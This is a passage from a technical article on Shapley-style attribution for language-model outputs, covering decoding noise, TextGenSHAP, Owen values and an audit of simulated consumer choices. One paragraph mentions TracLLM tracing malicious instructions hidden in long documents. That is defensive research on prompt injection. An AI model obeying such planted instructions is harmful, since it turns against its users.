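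The choice of credit rule also affects the noise. For ten players, with one answer per coalition, a Banzhaf value has a standard deviation of only 0.06σ because it weights all coalitions equally. A leave-one-out effect depends on two answers and has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, among rules that weight marginal contributions by coalition size, none tolerates more noise in the scores than the Banzhaf value before the ranking can change. The paper assigns value to training examples rather than parts of a prompt, and its proof assumes that the analyst evaluates every coalition.

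Caching and averaging don't remove the randomness of the original answer, which all the others are compared to. Suppose a model given a list of symptoms answers malaria in 60% of runs and dengue in 40%. A symptom that points towards malaria will tend to get positive credit if the original answer was malaria and negative credit if it was dengue. Both attributions can be correct, since they explain different answers. An analyst who wants to describe the model's usual behaviour could draw several original answers, compare each of the other answers to all of them, and average the similarities.

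### Setting the temperature to zero

Greedy decoding, which most interfaces offer as a temperature of zero, reduces the variation but often doesn't eliminate it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test with the open model Qwen3-235B. At temperature zero, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

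The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too.

When Thinking Machines used software that keeps the order of calculations the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, while the standard one took 26. People who run their own models can use such software if they accept the slowdown.

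Users of a commercial model have less control. OpenAI lets them set a random seed but promises only "(mostly) consistent output", and providers sometimes change their systems without notice, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users can't set GPT-5's temperature. In that study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. Results can therefore be stable across a whole benchmark and still vary for a single prompt, and an attribution explains the output for a single prompt.

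Fixed-answer scoring avoids decoding randomness because the model doesn't choose any tokens, but rounding still affects the probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the resulting variation on four open models and found it significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes which answer the attribution explains. If an application normally runs at a higher temperature, its users may rarely see the answer that greedy decoding produces.

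### The sliding window

The sliding window reduces the number of calls by removing only neighbouring players together. Ten players and a window of three give eight windows with eight coalitions each, or 64 calls. Some coalitions occur in several windows, and reusing their answers would cut the total to 36 calls. A window of one player gives leave-one-out effects, and a window that covers the whole prompt gives ordinary Shapley values.

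With a window of two, the credits are identical to those of L-SHAP with one neighbour on each side and $K = 1$. Like L-SHAP, the sliding window handles facts poorly when a prompt repeats them far apart.

Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game to show that the sliding window violates efficiency and symmetry. All four players together are worth 2. The pairs {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1 each, and the pairs {c, d} and {a, d} are worth 0. The window covers two players at a time. Under the paper's Algorithm 3, the players outside the window always stay in the prompt, so the two players inside divide the value they add to the outside pair.

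| Window | Value of the outside pair | Value added by the window | Credit per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b, c | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c, d | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Averaging over the windows gives a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.75 and d = 0.5. These add up to 3.25 instead of 2, so efficiency fails. Symmetry fails too, because a and c contribute equally to every coalition but get different credits.

The paper prints different figures for this game: 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. It gets them by omitting the players outside each window from the prompt, so the three windows have 1, 1 and 0 to divide among their players. The credits have the wrong total either way. The printed ones add up to 1.25, which is too little, while the algorithm as described assigns too much because, like leave-one-out, it counts the same joint effects more than once.

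### The experiment with symptom lists

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on a public dataset that matches diseases with lists of symptoms. Each prompt had four to ten symptoms, and each symptom was a player. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, set to a temperature of 0.2, to name the most likely condition. The value of a coalition was the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of its answer and the original answer. The researchers chose this task as an illustration and don't claim that their results support using language models for diagnosis.

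Naudot and colleagues treated the credits from fresh draws as the gold standard and measured how closely the other variants matched them, again using cosine similarity. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement was most stable for cached draws, less stable for a sliding window of three, and least stable for leave-one-out, which fluctuated noticeably. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for fresh and cached draws, and roughly linearly for the other two. They add that smaller windows didn't make the approximation proportionally worse, so a small window may be a reasonable compromise.

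But the gold standard is itself noisy, so if Naudot and colleagues had calculated it twice, the two versions would also have disagreed. The formula uses each coalition only once when calculating a player's credit, so that credit is exactly as noisy with fresh draws as with cached ones. With ten players, fresh draws take ten times as many model calls without bringing any single credit closer to its expected value.

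This limits how much agreement any method can achieve. If the credits are treated as a vector and the noise has a quarter of the squared length of the expected credits, a method that returned the expected credits perfectly would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.89 with the gold standard. Cached draws, which have noise of their own, would reach about 0.80. A lower score for leave-one-out could come from noise in its few answers, the different quantity it measures, or both.

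Running the gold standard a second time with fresh draws would have shown how closely its results agree between runs. Averaging many answers per coalition would make a better gold standard, but this is practical only for short lists. With 100 answers per coalition, four symptoms would take 1,600 calls and ten would take 102,400. The researchers also ran the comparison at temperature zero with a fixed seed, which should reduce the noise but may not remove it with a commercial model.

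### Checking an effect against chance

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a different approach, which tests whether changing a token alters the answers more than rerunning the same prompt does. It isn't a Shapley method, because it changes one token at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

The method replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, usually a word with a similar meaning. It then samples a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the altered one. The similarities among the original answers show how much the model's output varies by chance. The method compares these with the similarities between the two sets to calculate an effect size and a p-value for the token. It repeats this for several neighbours and averages the results.

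Comparing whole sets of answers also keeps information that an average score loses. An average similarity of 0.5 could mean that every new answer scores 0.5, or that half are identical to the original and the rest are completely different.

In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues found that none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, which a ranking alone would not have shown. They took this as a sign that the model was stable, but it could also mean that there were too few answers to detect an effect.

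Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They attribute the low correlations to differences between the models, but noise in the scores would lower them too. In another test, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when there were few answers per prompt and stabilized as the number grew.

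Users of llmSHAP can make a similar check by clearing the cache and repeating the whole calculation a few times. If that takes too many model calls, they can have the model answer the full prompt about 20 times, measure the standard deviation of the scores and, for ten players, multiply it by 0.22. The result is a rough estimate of the noise in each credit when each coalition gets one answer. It may be too low, because the model's answers could vary more when most of the prompt's words are missing.

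## TextGenSHAP: explaining answers drawn from long documents

The prompts in llmSHAP's experiment had at most ten players. A system that answers questions from retrieved documents can put thousands of words into the prompt, and sampling coalitions of that many players may take hours. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that is faster for such prompts and doesn't require a list of possible answers in advance.

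### Counting changes of answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, but there are too many texts to compute every probability. Decoding finds one or a few likely answers, and Enouen and colleagues treat the probability of every other answer as zero. They therefore can't use log-probability as the score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Instead they adapt the Shapley–Shubik power index, a measure of voting power from 1954. Voters join a coalition in random order, and a voter's power is the probability of being the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In TextGenSHAP, the voters are parts of the prompt and the candidates are the possible answers. Let $\mathbf{p}(S)$ be the list of all answers' probabilities when only the players in $S$ are present. The credit of player $i$ is

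$$\boldsymbol{\phi}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \, \big[\mathbf{p}(S \cup \{i\}) - \mathbf{p}(S)\big]_+$$

where the plus sign means that every negative number in the brackets becomes zero. The credit is also a list, with one number for each answer. (The 2023 version of *TextGenSHAP* prints weights that don't give Shapley's average for three or more players, but its algorithm samples joining orders and doesn't need them.)

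Under greedy decoding, $\mathbf{p}(S)$ is 1 for the answer the model writes and 0 for all others. If adding a player changes the answer, the old answer's value falls by 1 and the new answer's value rises by 1, and the formula keeps only the increase. A player's credit for an answer is therefore the share of joining orders in which adding the player switches the model to that answer.

Suppose we ask a model who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Document A names Wilhelm Röntgen, the right answer, and document B is about a later winner, Ernest Lawrence. The model answers "Marie Curie" when given neither document, "Ernest Lawrence" when given only B, and "Röntgen" whenever A is present.

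| Joining order | When A arrives | When B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Curie becomes Röntgen | no change |
| B, A | Lawrence becomes Röntgen | Curie becomes Lawrence |

A switches the model's answer to Röntgen in both orders, so it gets a credit of 1 for that answer. B gets a credit of 0.5 for Lawrence. The next table compares these credits with ordinary Shapley values, which use the same probabilities but keep the minus signs.

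| Answer | A, ordinary | B, ordinary | A, TextGenSHAP | B, TextGenSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röntgen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawrence | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Curie | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary credits satisfy efficiency for each answer. The two documents' credits for Lawrence add up to 0, because the model doesn't give that answer with both documents or with neither. But each document's ordinary credits also add up to 0 across the answers, because the answer probabilities always sum to 1, so this total can't measure the document's influence. With TextGenSHAP, a document's total across the answers is the probability that adding it changes the answer.

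As a result, efficiency fails and no document can get negative credit. The credits for Lawrence now add up to 0.5, and the last two columns don't show that A makes Lawrence less likely. In a yes-or-no vote where extra support never hurts, exactly one voter is decisive in each order, so the voters' power adds up to 1, but a model can change its answer several times as documents are added, or never. In an example from Enouen and colleagues about the same question, the credits are 100% for Röntgen, 41% for Marie Curie and 28% for Ernest Lawrence.

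The printed algorithm differs from the formula because it starts each order with an empty string as the current answer instead of the model's answer to the fully masked prompt. As a result, the first document added almost always counts as switching the answer. With ten documents, one that never changes the answer would still get a score of about 10%. Starting from the model's answer to the fully masked prompt would fix this.

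Exact matching also counts answers as different when their wording differs only slightly. One of the paper's illustrations treats "Marie Curie" and "Marie Sklodowska Curie" as two answers, so a document could receive credit only for adding "Sklodowska" to the name.

### From documents to words

TextGenSHAP first calculates credits for whole documents. It then calculates credits for the sentences in each document whose credit reaches a threshold, set at 10% or 30% in the experiments. It divides sentences that reach a threshold in the same way, down to single words.

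For example, with ten documents of six sentences each and 25 tokens per sentence, sampling 100 joining orders of all 1,500 tokens takes 150,000 model runs. If only one document and one of its sentences pass, the three rounds take 1,000, 1,500 and 3,900 runs, or 6,400 in total.

The result approximates an Owen value, the variant that SHAP's partition explainer calculates. Here the groups are documents, so all the words of an opened document join before the next document arrives. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, describe the Owen value for image regions, with one or several levels of groups. With one level, let $K$ be the number of groups, $G$ the group that contains player $i$, and $g$ its size. For a set $T$ of other groups, let $Q_T$ be all the players in them. The Owen value is

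$$\phi_i^{O} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!} \sum_{S \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!} \big[v(Q_T \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup S)\big]$$

The formula applies Shapley's weights twice, once to the groups and once to the members of $G$. Symmetry between players holds only within a group, but efficiency still holds. The credits of a group's members add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. In the earlier game, for example, the question and the passage got 4.5 each when they were grouped, and 9 when they were merged into one player.

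This last property doesn't hold in TextGenSHAP. Suppose one word in a document changes the answer from Röntgen to Lawrence and a later word changes it back. Both words get credit even though the document as a whole didn't change the answer, so a word's credit isn't a share of its document's credit.

Leaving a document closed doesn't affect the word credits in other documents, because every group other than $G$ is either completely present or completely absent in the formula. But the analyst learns nothing about the closed document's own words, and there are two common ways to miss something important as a result.

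Duplicate documents can all fall below the 30% threshold for being opened. If four documents each state the answer and any one is enough, each is decisive in a quarter of the orders and gets only 25% of the credit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* points out that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so this is likely to happen in practice. A document can also be missed if its sentences offset each other, such as a claim and its correction. It may get no credit, although deleting either sentence would change the answer.

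Keeping a fixed number of groups avoids the problem with duplicates. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores, split each in half, and repeat until each group is a single text. They prove that, with exact Shapley values and $K$ at least as large as the number of texts responsible for an output, this method finds those texts if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is enough to produce it. Real documents may fit neither case, and sampling error can still remove a relevant group.

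### Checking a whole answer in one pass

The other savings come from avoiding repeated work. The models in these experiments belong to the T5 family. They have an encoder that turns the prompt into lists of numbers and a decoder that uses those numbers to write the answer one token at a time. The decoder normally runs once per token.

Checking a guessed answer is faster than generating one, because the decoder can compute the most likely next token at every position in a text in a single run. Speculative decoding uses this fast check to speed up ordinary text generation, typically by guessing two to ten tokens ahead. TextGenSHAP can guess the whole answer, since many coalitions lead to the same few answers. It stores every answer found so far in a tree, where answers with the same opening words share a branch.

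1. For the first coalition, the tree is empty. The model writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" in the normal way, and the answer goes into the tree.
2. The second coalition produces "Marie Sklodowska Curie". The decoder checks the tree in one run, finds that its preferred first token isn't there, and writes the answer normally. The tree gets a second branch.
3. The third produces "Marie Curie". The first token matches, but the second doesn't, so the model writes this answer normally too. It joins the tree as a fork after "Marie".
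4. The fourth produces "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" again. Every token matches, and one run of the decoder is enough.

To check all branches at once, the software lets each token in the tree attend only to the tokens before it on its own branch, so "Röntgen" has no effect on "Curie". The decoder accepts a stored answer only if it would have generated the same tokens itself, so the result is identical to greedy decoding apart from rounding.

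The method saves the most time when answers are a few words long and often recur. It would save little on summaries, because the model rarely generates exactly the same paragraph from two different coalitions.

### Reading each document once

Long prompts are also slow to process. In a standard encoder, every token can interact with every other, so doubling a prompt's length quadruples the number of pairs. Enouen and colleagues used Flash Attention, which computes these interactions using memory that grows in proportion to length. According to the 2023 version, this allowed inputs of up to 20,000 tokens on a single graphics processor.

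Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a variant of T5, allows further reductions in computation because its encoder reads each document separately. Tokens from different documents never interact in the encoder, so the table of interactions has one block per document and zeros everywhere else. Block-sparse attention skips the zeros. With ten documents of equal length, it computes only a tenth of the table.

Because the encoder reads each document separately, removing one document doesn't change the encoder's output for the others. TextGenSHAP therefore runs the encoder once, stores the output, and hides the absent documents from the decoder for each coalition. It can then process many coalitions in parallel. The stored output can be reused only when whole documents are the players, since masking a word changes the encoding of its document.

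### The measured times

Enouen and colleagues measured the time per explanation on one Nvidia A100, a processor with 40 GB of memory. They used prompts of ten documents each and sampled 100 joining orders. The table shows times before and after adding the tree of answers, for two versions of T5 that Google had tuned to follow instructions. Both had been trained on inputs of only 512 tokens, although researchers often run them on longer ones.

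| Thresholds (documents, sentences) | T5-XXL | T5-XXL with tree | T5-large | T5-large with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all tokens scored | 20.3 hours | | 12.3 hours | |
| 10%, 10% | 4.76 hours | 4.19 hours | 2.27 hours | 34.5 minutes |
| 30%, 10% | 2.09 hours | 1.57 hours | 56.0 minutes | 16.1 minutes |
| 30%, 30% | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours | 48.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

The fastest setting was about 18 times faster than the full calculation for T5-XXL and 74 times faster for T5-large. The thresholds saved more time than speculative decoding, although Wei and colleagues describe TextGenSHAP as speeding up Shapley values through speculative decoding. For T5-XXL at the strictest setting, the thresholds cut the time tenfold, and the tree then nearly halved the remaining time. The tree doesn't change the credits, but the thresholds produce Owen-style credits for only some of the words.

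For T5-FiD, the players were whole documents. An explanation took 5.25 minutes with normal decoding and 1.41 minutes with the tree. With the encoder's results reused, an explanation took 2.75 minutes when coalitions were processed one at a time, 23.6 seconds with ten at a time and 8.5 seconds with 100. Most of the speedup from reuse therefore came from processing coalitions together.

Sampling fewer orders also saves time. With ten orders, T5-XXL took about five minutes, compared with two hours for the full calculation. But if a document's true credit is 30%, its estimate from ten orders has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, versus about 5 with 100 orders, so whether the document passes a 30% threshold depends largely on chance.

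### Do the credits find better passages?

Enouen and colleagues also used the credits to reorder passages by their influence on the answer. A search model called Contriever had retrieved the passages from Wikipedia. The researchers measured recall, or how well the top of the list covers the relevant passages, and calculated the area under the recall curve for lists of up to 50 passages.

The test used questions from Natural Questions and the English part of MIRACL, a dataset for evaluating search. It included two Banzhaf versions, one that keeps each of the other passages with a probability of 50% and one that uses 10%. The method in the last row ranks passages by the model's attention weights and isn't a Shapley method.

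| Ranking | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| TextGenSHAP | 88.5 | 77.3 | 86.4 |
| Banzhaf, 50% | 88.6 | 78.2 | 86.2 |
| Banzhaf, 10% | 88.7 | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Attention weights | 88.4 | 78.3 | 84.3 |

On Natural Questions, TextGenSHAP beat Contriever by 4.3 points, but attention weights, which require no coalitions, did almost as well. On MIRACL's original labels, TextGenSHAP made the ranking worse. Enouen and colleagues attribute this to missing labels, because people had judged only ten passages per question. They had T5-XXL answer each question from the passages labelled relevant, then used these answers to identify other relevant passages. With the extended labels, TextGenSHAP beat Contriever by 1.9 points.

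Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. For the question "What do grasshoppers eat?", annotators had rejected a passage describing grasshoppers as plant-eaters, and TextGenSHAP ranked it second. Still, the extended labels are biased towards passages that contain an answer T5-XXL would give, and such passages are likely to influence a similar model. The improvement on these labels is therefore weaker evidence than an improvement on human labels would be.

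Only the 10% Banzhaf version improved on Contriever in all three columns, possibly because it handles duplicates better. If five passages contain the answer and any one is enough, each of them is decisive only when the other four are absent. This has a probability of 66% when each passage is present 10% of the time, 20% under Shapley's weights, and 6% when each passage is present half the time. With 100 samples, a credit of 6% is hard to distinguish from zero.

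The answers improved less. When T5-XXL answered from passages chosen with TextGenSHAP, the area under its accuracy curve on Natural Questions rose from 50.5 to 52.7. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 5 to 10 points, which seems to come from letting the system give several answers and counting a question as correct if any of them is right. With three answers, TextGenSHAP scored 66.2 and a majority-vote method scored 55.2. With five, the scores were 69.6 and 63.9.

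None of these tests measures faithfulness. If a misleading passage causes a wrong answer, a faithful method should rank that passage first, which would lower recall.

### What carries over to current models

The times are from 2023, when T5 was a common choice for research. Most current language models have only a decoder, which reads the prompt and writes the answer, so only some of the savings still apply.

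Counting switches works with any model that returns text, as long as the answers are short and decoding is deterministic. Random decoding makes some answers switch by chance, and these switches can't cancel out. Suppose a model answers "malaria" in 60% of runs and "dengue" in 40%, whatever else is in the prompt. Two runs then disagree 48% of the time, so a word with no effect would get a total credit of 0.48 if every coalition got one fresh answer, but its ordinary Shapley value would be zero on average. Estimating each answer's probability from many runs before taking the difference reduces this bias.

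Opening only important documents also works with decoder-only models. In *AttriBoT* (2024), Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested one such model, Llama 3.1 70B, on questions that require several paragraphs. A paragraph's leave-one-out effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects, so an unimportant paragraph rarely contained important sentences. These effects aren't Shapley values, and leave-one-out misses paragraphs and sentences that have duplicates.

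Wang and colleagues tested repeated halving on Llama 3.1 8B by hiding malicious instructions in long documents. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, 94% of the passages TracLLM selected were malicious, compared with 68% for ordinary Shapley sampling with a similar amount of computation. TracLLM also combines scores from several methods. One of them, which scores each passage alone, reached 94% by itself in about four seconds, while TracLLM took 404 seconds. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of halving.

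The tree of answers also works with a decoder-only model, but the model still has to process the remaining documents for each coalition. When the prompt has thousands of tokens and the answer has three, this step may take most of the time.

A standard decoder-only model allows only part of the reuse that the encoder does, because the stored results for each document depend on everything before it. Removing the second document invalidates the results for the third and all later ones, so only the results for text before the first change can be reused. Liu and colleagues calculate that this saves about half the work of computing leave-one-out effects, and they measured a speed-up of 1.6 times. Shapley sampling could save a similar share if documents are added one at a time, because each coalition then differs from the previous one by a single document. Block-sparse attention doesn't apply unless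 the model was built to read documents separately.

Flash Attention does carry over, since it changes how the computer performs the calculation and not which tokens interact. People who run open models can combine it with the tree and stored results. Users of a commercial model usually can't control these parts, but they can still count switches and avoid dividing unimportant documents into smaller pieces.

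## An audit of simulated consumer choices, word by word

TextGenSHAP scores whole documents first because long prompts contain too many words to test one by one. In a prompt of a few dozen words, every word can be a player. Mohammadi uses prompts of this size to find out what drives a model's choices when it simulates a consumer. The study first appeared in 2024 with tests on Llama 2. A rewritten version from November 2026 replaces those tests with larger ones on four newer models.

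Market researchers often ask people to choose between products that differ in a few attributes, such as price, and infer from the choices how much each attribute is worth. These conjoint studies are slow and expensive. A language model can answer the same questions within minutes, and Suchecki and Florès (2026) point out in *Answering the persona, not the person* that it can also stand in for groups that are hard to reach. The evidence they review is mixed. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, simulated answers reproduced people's rankings about 90% as reliably as people did when they answered twice. But across 19 studies in which models received detailed data about real individuals, the simulated answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those individuals' own answers.

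Researchers usually check a simulation against human results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes such checks, including whether demand falls as the price rises and whether estimates of willingness to pay resemble those from human conjoint studies. A simulation could pass both and still depend heavily on the wording of the question, and Mohammadi measures this dependence.

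### The flight question and its score

In the main example, the model chooses between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The prompt ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B."

Each of the two flights has one of two prices and one of two travel times, which makes 16 tasks. In ten, one flight is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In four, the flights are identical. Only two tasks, including the example above (task 7), involve a trade-off. Mohammadi built 16 hotel tasks and 16 smartphone tasks in the same way. The models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, all of which researchers can run on their own machines.

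The score of a prompt $x$ is the log-odds of "A" against "B":

$$f(x) = \log p(\text{A} \mid x) - \log p(\text{B} \mid x)$$

A positive score means A is more likely, and zero means both letters are equally likely. These log odds compare only the two letters, whereas those in SHAP's vodka example compared a token with every other token. On task 7, Muse Glimmer chose A with probability 0.438, which gives a score of −0.25.

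Mohammadi reads the probabilities directly, so decoding adds no randomness. The score also leaves out anything the model might write other than the two letters. For one unaltered prompt, Gemma 4 12B gave those letters a combined probability of only 5%, although its median was close to 100%.

Mohammadi switched reasoning off for Qwen and Gemma and set Muse Glimmer to its lowest reasoning level so that the first token would be the answer. The results therefore describe immediate answers by fairly small models. The study doesn't show whether a model that reasons first would depend less on wording or depend on it differently.

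Even invisible changes to the prompt changed the models' probability of choosing A. Four zero-width spaces raised Muse Glimmer's from 0.438 to 0.531, and adding a fifth brought it to exactly 0.5. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 0.915 to 0.593. A researcher who recorded only the more likely letter would have missed Gemma's drop, because the answer was still A.

### The edit game: ten rewordings and a price change

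Mohammadi defines a game whose players are changes to the prompt, because testing changes one at a time doesn't show how to divide their joint effect. A player is present when its change has been made, so the reference prompt is the original question and every coalition gives a readable prompt.

Ten of the eleven players are edits that shouldn't matter. Four change words, such as "costs" to "is priced at" or "Flight" to "Option", and six change spacing, punctuation or layout. The eleventh switches the price of flight A to the other level, a difference of $150. Eleven players form 2,048 coalitions, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. Mohammadi left out two further edits, including "do you prefer" to "would you choose", because people might disagree about whether they preserve the meaning.

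Muse Glimmer's credits for the ten edits add up to 0.50 on task 7 at the original price. By the efficiency property, this sum equals the change in score from making all ten edits. The score rises from −0.25 to 0.25, so the model switches from B to A even though the flights are the same.

The edits also change the effect of the price. Raising the price of A lowered the score by 3.25 in the original wording but by 2.50 with all ten edits. The effects of some edits even changed sign. Putting both flights on one line raised the score by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when it came last, but its Shapley value of −0.08 doesn't show either effect.

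Ignoring signs, the ten edits together got more credit than the price change on half of the flight tasks for Qwen and Muse Glimmer. For the two Gemma models, the price change got more credit on three quarters of the tasks. These comparisons are between ten players and one. For Muse Glimmer, the median credit was 1.51 for the price change and at most 0.33 for any single edit. The combined figure is still relevant because anyone who writes a question makes all these choices of wording and layout at once.

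### The word game: 49 players

In the second game, the players are the words of the question in one prompt. A value such as "5 hours" counts as one player, and so does each line break. An underscore replaces each absent word, so the reference prompt is mostly underscores.

The flight question has 49 players and therefore more than 500 trillion coalitions. Mohammadi sampled 1,000 joining orders for each task, which takes about 49,000 prompts, some of them repeats. The table shows the largest credits for Muse Glimmer on task 7 and the credits for all four prices and times. Positive numbers favour A.

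| Part of the prompt | Shapley value | Effect alone | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" before the second flight | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
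| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |

The letter "B" at the end of the instruction ranks first. The instruction as a whole received a median of 40% of Muse Glimmer's credit across the 16 flight tasks. Mohammadi concludes that this model's answer depends more on the instruction about how to answer than on the flights.

The reference prompt, made of underscores, suggests a less surprising explanation. It must score about 3.1, because the 49 credits add up to about −3.4 and the full prompt scores −0.25. Muse Glimmer therefore chooses A about 96% of the time when it sees no question. The credits account for the change from there to a nearly even choice, and much of that change may come from words that show there is an option B. Adding "B." to the underscores is enough to make B the more likely answer.

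### What the attribute share can show

Mohammadi summarises each word game with the attribute share, the part of all credit that goes to the prices and travel times. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of those four players, the share is

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in N} |\phi_i|}$$

For Muse Glimmer on task 7, the four prices and times held 11.2% of the credit, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 12.4%. They would hold 8.2% if all 49 players had equal credit, so the low share is not strong evidence that the model hardly considered the flights. The next table gives the median share across the 16 flight tasks. Its last column, which is not in the study, converts that share into the ratio of the average credit of a price or time to the average credit of the other players.

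| Model | Median attribute share | Credit relative to other players |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 6.8 |

For Muse Glimmer, a price or time got about as much credit as any other player in the prompt. For Gemma 4 31B, it got nearly seven times as much, but prices and times together still received less than half of the total credit. To reach 50%, the average price or time would need more than 11 times the credit of the average other player. A wordier question could lower this share by adding players, even if the model responded to prices in the same way.

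The share can still be compared between models given the same prompts, and the differences in the table are large and fairly consistent across products. Muse Glimmer's median was below 10% for flights, hotels and smartphones. The highest of the 12 medians was 40.1%, for Gemma 4 31B on smartphones.

A model with a low share may still be able to use prices. On the ten flight tasks with a clearly better option, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 0.9. There is also no human figure to compare the share with. A person would need words such as "costs" and "or" to understand the question too, so some credit for them doesn't indicate a fault.

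### Why the $350 gets almost no credit

Deleting "$350", the price of flight B, from the full prompt would lower the probability of choosing A from 44% to 15%, a leave-one-out effect of 1.50 in favour of A. But the price's Shapley value is −0.03, which, taken alone, would suggest that it barely matters and, if anything, favours B, the more expensive flight.

Both figures are correct. The leave-one-out effect measures the influence of "$350" in the complete prompt, which shows that B costs more than A. When underscores replace all the other words, "$350" isn't tied to either option, and it moves the score by 0.25 towards B. The Shapley value averages the effect over every stage from that prompt to the complete one. With 49 players, the complete prompt has a weight of only 1/49, so the effect of 1.50 contributes just 0.03.

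Most of the other stages also lack information the model needs. Suppose the price can support A only when four other words are present, such as the other price and the labels of the two flights. The price is added last among those five words in only a fifth of the orders. In the rest, the comparison is incomplete when the price is added, and small shifts towards B can cancel the effect.

The other prices and times follow the same pattern, with leave-one-out effects about 6 to 10 times their Shapley values. All four are among the seven players with the largest leave-one-out effects. If the attribute share used those effects instead of Shapley values, it would be about 25% on this task rather than 11.2%.

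The disagreement extends beyond task 7. On Muse Glimmer's flight tasks, the Shapley value had the same sign as the leave-one-out effect for a median of 70% of the words, and the same sign as the effect of the word alone for a median of 59%. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting all three numbers, which requires no extra kind of data because the model must score every prompt anyway.

### Larger players raise the share

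Mohammadi tested how the attribute share depends on the choice of players by regrouping the words in the same 16 flight prompts for Qwen. One version divides each prompt into ten spans, four of which contain a price or time and the words around it, such as "costs $200". Another keeps the four prices and times separate and combines everything else into a single player. The last column of the table is again an addition.

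| Players | Median attribute share | Share if all players had equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| 49 words and other parts | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| 10 spans | 40.8% | 40% |
| 4 values and one remainder | 64.7% | 80% |

The share more than triples from the first row to the last, and it rose on all 16 tasks under both groupings. But relative to equal credit, the credit for prices and times falls, from more than twice their equal share in the first row to about their equal share in the second and less than that in the third. A researcher could use the first row to argue that the model responds mostly to wording, or the last to argue that it responds mostly to prices.

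The increase has several causes. In the span game, the prices' credit includes that of the surrounding words. In the game with one remainder, words that push towards A and words that push towards B cancel within a single player before the share is computed from absolute values. Combining players also changes how Shapley's rule divides joint effects, which can lower the share. In one of Mohammadi's made-up examples, an attribute adds 1 to the score, word b subtracts 1/3, and the presence of the attribute, b and word c together subtracts another 1. The attribute's credit is then 2/3, b's is −2/3 and c's is −1/3, so the attribute's share is 40%. If b and c are combined into one player, the attribute's credit is 1/2 and the combined player's is −5/6, so the share falls to 37.5%.

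The median also depends on which words count as attributes. Including words such as "flights", "costs" and the option labels raises it to 75.7% in the 49-player game, though the credits stay the same. Using other placeholders and score scales kept the median between 16.4% and 24.6%.

### Does "only $200" make a flight more attractive?

People often react differently to the same facts when the presentation changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. In the 2024 version, Mohammadi added "only" to the price of a flight and found that Llama 2 chose that flight more often. A single rewording of the rest of the question removed the effect. The current version tests 1,024 rewordings.

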